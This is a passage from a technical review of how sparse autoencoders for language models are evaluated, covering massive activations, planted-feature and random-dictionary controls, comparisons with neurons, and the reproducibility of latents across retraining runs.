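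Comparing decoder directions also makes the most important latents look like accidents of training. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then trained SAEs from other random starting points and counted how many of the top 50 latents had a close match, defined as a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's.

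| Language model | Variance along PC1 | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 latents with a match | The same after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 87% | 93.5% |
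| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92% | 94.5% |

The SAE for Qwen captures the largest share of total variance in the table, but the smallest share of the variance outside PC1. The SAE for Gemma 2 9B captures the smallest share of total variance. In the first four models, about half to two-thirds of all latents had a match, and the top 50 latents were less likely to have one.

The mismatch arises because an SAE can build the same direction from different sets of latents. Suppose it has to reconstruct a vector of length 10 along PC1. It can use one latent pointing along PC1, with a value of 10. It can also use two latents that lean 60 degrees to either side of PC1, each with a value of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. A second training run may pick latents that lean in different directions. If a researcher sets one of the pair to zero, the other's sideways part, of length 8.7,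 no longer cancels and damages the activation. The deleted latent then appears very important, though it had no meaning of its own. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models and found that removing only the sideways parts of the top latents caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

TopK training doesn't favor either of these solutions, since both reconstruct the vector exactly and stay within the allowed number of active latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem. The older L1 penalty favors the single latent, because the penalty is 10 for the single latent and 20 for the pair. In SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top latents had a match in every model tested. Adding a mild L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no effect on sparsity or error.

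Delisle and Tan's main correction is to remove PC1 before the SAE sees the activation and add it back to the reconstruction. This resembles Deng and colleagues' channel, but with one dimension instead of 24 and a direction computed in advance. The error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%, and the substitution loss for Qwen fell by 44%. With an existing SAE, researchers can exclude latents that partly align with PC1 from the ranking. The filtered ranking also gave more useful latents. In Pythia-1.4B, editing five of the top 50 latents to switch a verb between "is" and "are" never worked with the original ranking, but worked 32% of the time with the filtered one.

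Most public dictionaries are less affected than these figures suggest. Total and outside-PC1 errors were within about 5% of each other in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, partly because of how their makers normalise the activations. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside PC1 was typically about twice the total. For Qwen-Scope it was nearly 100 times the total, but the gap almost disappeared once Delisle and Tan left out the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, as the Qwen team had done in training. Even with PC1 removed, dictionaries from different runs agreed only partly, with 44% to 68% of all latents having a match in another run.

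### Building activations out of latents

Reconstruction tests whether latents can reproduce a real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) instead combined latents into new activations and tested whether GPT-2 small responded to them as it does to real ones. If an activation were just a collection of independent features, any plausible combination of latents should produce the same kind of response as a real activation.

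The researchers relied on a known quirk of the model. If an early activation moves gradually towards another, the final layer hardly changes at first and then changes abruptly. The jump comes sooner when the target is a real activation than when it is a random point. They moved each of 1,000 layer 1 activations in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest.

| Target | Average step | Distance from real activations |
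|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41 | 0 |
| Latents matched for frequency and similarity | 43 | 0.11 |
| Latents matched for frequency only | 50 | 0.28 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52 | 0.45 |

The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the "frequency only" targets, the researchers replaced every active latent with another that is active about as often and kept the original latent's value. These targets were only a little better than random points. For the better targets, they also chose the new latents so that their directions were about as similar to the strongest latent's direction as in the real activation.

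Part of that improvement came from distance, since the "frequency only" targets were further from the starting points. Small disturbances to a real activation have little effect on the final layer. In a second test, even the better synthetic activations were less stable, and the SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of the difference. The experiment used one early layer of a small model and ten-token prompts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. But it suggests that which latents occur together, and at what angles, is part of what an activation contains, and a list of active latents leaves this out. Steering also calls for caution, because changing one latent without changing the latents that usually occur with it may produce an activation that the model would never have produced.

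### What reconstruction says about features

Variance explained and substitution loss can rank SAEs differently. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for four layers of Pythia-1.4B. At each layer after the first, the SAE reconstructed only the part of the activation that a linear map couldn't predict from the previous chosen layer. These SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Yet they gave a lower prediction loss at every L0 when the researchers replaced all four layers with reconstructions of the original activations. When each SAE instead received activations affected by the errors of the earlier SAEs, they gave a lower loss only at L0s of 160 and 320. Substitution loss is the better guide to whether an SAE keeps the information the model uses, but neither measure evaluates individual latents.

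A poor reconstruction is good evidence that a dictionary is incomplete. If an SAE leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, a researcher who finds no latent for deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, because the representation may be in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. But a poor reconstruction isn't evidence that the dictionary's existing latents are wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge latent could match a real feature even if most of the others in its dictionary were useless.

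A good reconstruction shows that the active latents together preserve most of the information in the activation, but the SAE may still divide that information differently from the language model. Latents from many different dictionaries can add up to the same vector, as the latents leaning to either side of PC1 did. SAEs have reconstructed artificial activations well without recovering most of the features planted in them. A diffusion model of activations, which has no dictionary, can also achieve a lower substitution loss than an SAE.

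## Evidence from controls: planted features, random dictionaries and the model's own neurons

Researchers can test an SAE by making artificial activations out of directions they have picked, training the SAE on these, and seeing whether it finds the directions. They can't check an SAE trained on a real language model this way, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

### Planted features

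Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them, with strengths that varied somewhat around 1. Activations built this way fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They also gave every SAE the correct width (3,200) and the correct L0 (20), which nobody can do for a real model. A planted direction counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random directions would reach only about 0.35.

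When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance, which would seem a decent result on a real model. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, so the other designs must have built their reconstructions from wrong directions.

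In real text, some features are far more common than others. The researchers imitated this by varying how often features appeared, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Because the planted features vary so much in frequency, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that learns only common features therefore misses most of the planted features but much less of the content of a typical activation. However, the 71% explained variance is higher than 55%, so some of the variance explained by the weaker designs probably came from latents that matched no planted feature.

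Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. They don't recommend TopK on that basis, because it had no such advantage in their tests on a real model.

The planted features occurred independently, whereas real ones are correlated. The researchers argue that correlations would only make the task harder. But their task was already harder than the real one in one respect, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions (20 in 100), while Gemma 2 2B had about one active latent for every 29 (80 in 2,304). They also tried the four designs on the correlated artificial features of *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, although every design explained at least 77% of the variance.

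The experiment shows that good reconstruction isn't evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, even when those directions exist. It is weaker evidence against the three SAE designs, which might do better with other training settings or less crowded activations.

### The wrong number of active latents

On a real model, researchers have to guess L0. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who also made *SynthSAEBench*, argued in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that a wrong guess makes an SAE mix features that tend to occur together.

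A small example shows how this can happen when L0 is too low. Suppose a language model stores French along (1, 0) and legal text along (0, 1), each with strength 1. Half the tokens are French only, a quarter are legal only, and a quarter are both. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token, and we ignore the decoder's offset.

If the decoder directions match the two features, the reconstruction is perfect except on French legal text, where it misses one feature and has a squared error of 1. The average error is then 0.25. Tilting the legal latent's direction 32 degrees towards French, to (0.53, 0.85), raises the error on purely legal text from 0 to 0.28 but lowers the error on French legal text from 1 to 0.11. The average drops to about 0.10, so training favours the tilted direction.

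With two latents allowed per token, the correct directions give no error, so tilting them has no benefit. The correct dictionary was available in both cases, and it did worse than the tilted one only because of the L0 setting.

This fault would be hard to spot from examples. The tilted latent is active only on legal text, so a researcher would name it "legal", and the name would predict its activations perfectly. But steering with it would also add some French. L0 was correct in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, so a wrong L0 can't explain the missing features there. SAEs for real models may have this fault as well as the others.

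### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also devised controls for real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained versions with some weights held at or near their random starting values. If a test requires a dictionary of real features to score well, these versions should do much worse.

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
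- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely settles which texts activate a latent.
- In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can move, but whenever one drifts below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, the training code pushes it back.

The headline results make full training look almost pointless. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretation against 0.90 for full SAEs, 0.69 on sparse probing against 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing (the RAVEL test from SAEBench) against 0.72. However, these figures don't all belong to the same version. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Here are the averages of three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

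| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No handicapped version matches the full SAE on every measure. Across both language models, the full SAEs were significantly ahead in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and causal editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. That is a fairly clear lead, given only three runs per side in each comparison.

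The soft-frozen version also isn't really random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct, but a latent can be useful without reaching the feature. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can point that part almost anywhere. The encoder is unrestricted, so the latent can learn to be active on exactly the French text, and it would be surprising if such an SAE scored badly.

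The researchers also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which cuts the sideways part to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So these scores depend only a little on where the decoder directions point.

Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their random starting points, at least early in training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its decoder directions had moved little. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that much of an SAE's apparent performance comes from making good use of random directions. This might also help explain why dictionaries trained from different starting points agree only partly.

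The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are better controls if each is used with the right test. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder version has a trained encoder, so its good probing score is not very surprising. The full SAE outscores the frozen encoder on probing by 0.72 to 0.64 with one latent and by 0.85 to 0.73 with five. Its lead on automated interpretation is larger, as only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The full SAE also beats the frozen decoder by 0.72 to 0.55 on causal editing, where the decoder directions matter too.

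On that reading, an SAE does learn something from training. But a random encoder still scores 0.64 on probing, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches in such a large dictionary. A probing score of 0.65 is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

Causal editing has a worse problem, since neither the full SAEs nor the handicapped versions edited much in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The full SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the handicapped versions 0.48 to 0.52, but half of the score is for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama failed completely in training, explaining none of the variance and doing no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The near-equal scores in these layers therefore don't mean that random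 dictionaries edit as well as trained ones.

So the results from random dictionaries mainly discredit the metrics, or at least the habit of quoting them without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how people evaluate SAEs and does not judge SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone with a new design train all three handicapped versions alongside it and report the gap on each test.

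### Random language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs find interpretable latents even in untrained transformers. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues compare this to a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the huge number of regions tested.

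The analogy is a useful warning, but the SAE result has a more ordinary explanation than luck. A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own embedding, and the residual stream still carries that embedding to later layers. If an SAE has a latent for the token "bridge", that latent is about bridges, and a description of it will predict its activations on new text. But the latent doesn't show what the language model has learned, because the model hasn't been trained.

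In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions of the neurons in a randomly initialised Gemma 2 2B. These neurons got 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the trained model's neurons and 0.78 for an SAE. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three scores were 0.66, 0.75 and 0.82. Most of each score can therefore be reached without any training. In both models, the SAE's lead over the random neurons is modest, though larger than the trained neurons' lead.

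Defenders of SAEs can accept all of this and point to tests that involve the model's answers. Templeton and colleagues ablated latents on the question about Kobe Bryant and measured the effects on the right answer, which a random transformer hasn't learned. This defence works for that experiment but not for causal methods in general, since Méloux and colleagues list causal analyses among the methods that can give plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against stated alternatives, such as a random model.

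### Why neurons looked hopeless

The other obvious control is the language model's own neurons, which need no extra training. SAEs became popular partly because neurons had proved so hard to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes two results from 2023. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater had no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the neurons less interpretable.

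These results were fair evidence about the models and tools of the time, but Bricken and colleagues' transformer had only 512 neurons. Some later comparisons were less fair, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Those comparisons used the MLP's output in place of its neurons. That output is the neurons' activations projected back to the size of the residual stream, and its coordinates, unlike the neurons, aren't a privileged basis.

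Arora and colleagues tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept a chosen set of units, called the circuit, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the gap between the two verbs' logits remained. If the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every unit set to its average and 3.8 with only the circuit kept, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

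Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. A smaller gap remained between neurons and SAE latents, and it came from how the researchers ranked units by importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between the original sentence and one with the other verb form, and it can be noisy in deep models. The researchers switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests, which is about as many units as were needed with SAE latents.

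This refutes the belief that circuits made of neurons must be large. It is weaker evidence on whether the neurons mean anything, because a small circuit can still consist of 200 unreadable parts. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and the sentences came from four templates. To study what neurons mean, the researchers examined how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

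Unlike neuron circuits, SAE circuits may need to include the SAE's reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret, as a component. But the change of ranking method helped neurons a lot, MLP-output latents slightly, and residual-stream latents not at all. A better ranking method for latents might reopen the gap between latents and neurons.

### Neurons and latents on the same benchmark

Ye and colleagues ran neurons through SAEBench as if they were latents. An MLP already has the right form for this: each neuron has a value and a fixed vector, and the MLP's output is the sum of the vectors weighted by the values. The SAEs came from public suites such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They were all trained on MLP outputs, so the comparison doesn't directly cover the residual stream. Ye and colleagues also tested a version that keeps only the ten neurons with the highest activations on each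 token. These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | SAE latents | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sparse probing | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

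Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a limited advantage, and count the low absorption score in the neurons' favour. It is doubtful that the score should count, because random neurons also have almost no absorption (last column). A unit that doesn't represent "starts with S" can't have an exception for "snake".

In the table, SAEs do reasonably well on both sparsity and variance explained, which is a better argument for them than the small differences in interpretability. Using all the neurons explains all the variance by definition, but it isn't sparse. Using only the top ten is sparse, and their descriptions are about as good as those of the latents, but they explain only 16% of the variance. The SAE was also about four times as good as the neurons at removing spurious correlations, and the result for Llama 3.1 8B was similar (0.22 against 0.05), though Ye and colleagues found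 these scores very unstable.

One of the researchers then judged 50 random units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The researcher found a pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the units from the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE latents and 27 of the transcoder latents. With only one judge and such small samples, the difference between 14 and 15 means nothing. The SAE's result is still discouraging, because the judge saw no pattern in the ten strongest examples for 70% of the sampled latents.

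Methods with similar scores can find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons with the latents of the transcoder, which imitates the MLP containing those neurons. Only 3% of the latents had a near-identical neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 66% had no neuron with a similarity of 0.3 or more. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons into simpler parts or learned units that the model doesn't use.

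### The return to neurons in late 2026

Cammarata's essay goes much further than these comparisons, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. His main evidence is from Inception v1, the vision model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same. He argues that those changes shouldn't have helped if the model had been representing more features than it had room for.

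He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to neurons that come to detect more patterns step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata's figures for language models are rough. A neuron in a current model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. He admits that the figures depend on how far down into weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. The gap between 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 is too large for definitions alone to explain, though the two figures measure different things.

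In November, Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The focus on neurons was a considerable change of direction for the company, which had trained SAEs for Llama 3 two years earlier. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts' neurons to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the model use it. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

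AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. For strong activations, replacing a neuron's real values with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the ablation damage that could be undone. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

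The 95% calls for the same caution as other detection scores against random text. The other two results are more impressive, especially as many of EleutherAI's 2024 descriptions of SAE latents had failed the test of writing new passages. But the comparison across two years is unfair to the latents, because Tigges and colleagues' agents could experiment on each neuron and were much better than the models EleutherAI had. SAE latents might now do as well if described by the same agents.

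Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows program on November 23 study neurons by their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. The neuron adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

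This is a good objection to the older evidence, because the 2023 studies judged neurons mostly by the text that activates them. It also applies to latents, since their descriptions tend to leave out their outputs. A fair comparison would judge both neurons and latents by their outputs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by their examples and outputs, without any training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is one of the tasks people most want SAEs to do.

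### How many neurons it takes

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied to Goodfire within weeks. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues had reported. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

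In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons the model kept. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active on every token. Counting its neurons, inneratom-ai finds that the model kept about 18%, though 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which decides which tokens an expert sees. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

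If neurons turn out to be readable, these counts are the best argument for still using an SAE. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. For the same models, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an SAE that sparse may well increase the loss by more than 2.9%, but a person can read 60 descriptions for one token and not 286,000.

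A neuron also covers only what one MLP adds, while a residual-stream latent can draw on everything written to the stream so far. To learn from neurons whether a model at layer 30 has recognised that a question is about California, a researcher would have to add up the contributions of 30 MLPs and would still miss those of the attention heads. This is a reason to expect latents to be more convenient, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, since neurons have beaten residual-stream latents as single-unit probes in tests of a diffusion model of activations.

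If Cammarata is right about superposition, SAEs lose the theory that motivated them. Their latents wouldn't become wrong, but researchers would need a different reason to train SAEs. In 2023, they could say that the model's own units were unintelligible. They now have to show that an SAE's summary of the model's activations is useful enough to justify the error it introduces.

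## Evidence from retraining: do different dictionaries agree?

If an SAE's latents are the language model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same layer with different random starting weights, a different width or different text should learn many of the same latents. If most of them change, the latents depend on how the SAE was trained at least as much as on the model.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two SAEs can share the same error. In the earlier example of an SAE with too low an L0, tilting the "legal" latent towards French gave a lower loss, so every run would tend to learn the tilted version. Retraining can therefore show that a latent is an accident of one run, but it can't prove that the latent matches a feature of the model.

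### What counts as the same latent

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE may correspond to latent 12,000 in another. Researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7. Random directions would almost never reach it. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given latent's would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. The threshold is still fairly loose, since directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

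Some researchers match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Others pair the latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules gave almost the same set of matched latents.

### Changing the seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) drew attention to the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of a single latent in the other SAE. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000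 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average. But if a researcher trains one SAE and finds no latent for a concept, a different seed might have produced one.

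These figures are for MLPs. Paulo and Belrose found even less overlap on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so any agreement between those SAEs may partly come from their shared starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions can stay close to their initial directions for much of training, which makes this more likely.

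Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger test on the residual stream. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The shares varied a lot between models, layers and widths:

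| Language model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 22% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 3% | 43% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 6% | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 1% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 0.5% | 51% | 2% |

This is much better than 30%, though the matching rule was easier to satisfy because it ignored the encoder. With longer training on GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

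The same researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of latents that were stable across retraining fell sharply. Descriptions of these latents could still get high detection scores, as in the earlier experiments on untrained transformers. Retraining therefore reveals a difference between trained and random models that automated interpretation can miss, which is the best reason to use it as a routine check.

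A high stability score can also come with worse reconstruction. At an L0 of about 60, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. The penalty may lead training to the same solution every time, out of several that fit the activations about equally well, and that solution needn't be the one the language model uses. Delisle and Tan showed that massive activations can make the most important latents look the least reproducible, so scores for small groups of latents also need careful interpretation.

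### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The descriptions of unstable latents were often about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Because unstable latents were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

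The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a part of the space with fewer effective dimensions, and this part was much the same from run to run, so the latents weren't just noise. The SAEs probably find the same region but divide it up differently. If a language model stores 20 features as directions in a single plane, any two directions that aren't parallel are enough to describe every point in the plane, so an SAE can represent it well in many ways, and the random seed determines which one it learns. In a test on artificial activations with 20 features in a plane and 80 outside it, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

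They don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way. But where they do, a researcher could trust the region but not the individual latents in it. Researchers could also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues assembled an SAE from the most reproducible latents of many SAEs, then trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench, it did slightly better on probing and interpretation and slightly worse on the two tests that set latents to zero.

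### Changing the amount of data

After a short training run, an SAE can appear fully trained even though its latents would still change a lot with more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full-data SAEs, but only 2% of the BatchTopK latents matched a latent in the full-data SAE on both encoder and decoder. This share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%.

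Agreement was much higher on a looser measure. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, regardless of how similar the two latents were. But latents paired this way can have little in common. In the ReLU SAEs, one pair consisted of a latent for medical words and a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely by chance unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs trained from independent starting weights would probably agree even less.

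### Changing the width: splitting and absorption

When a general latent breaks up into more specific ones in a wider dictionary, researchers call it feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a wider SAE, they found three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", which can be used together to detect tokens starting with either.

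Absorption is the harmful kind of splitting. Suppose a language model has a direction s for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction t for the word "short", both of length 1. The activation for most words that start with S contains s, and the activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE could learn one latent for each direction. Both latents would then have a value of 1 on "short", for an L1 penalty of 2.

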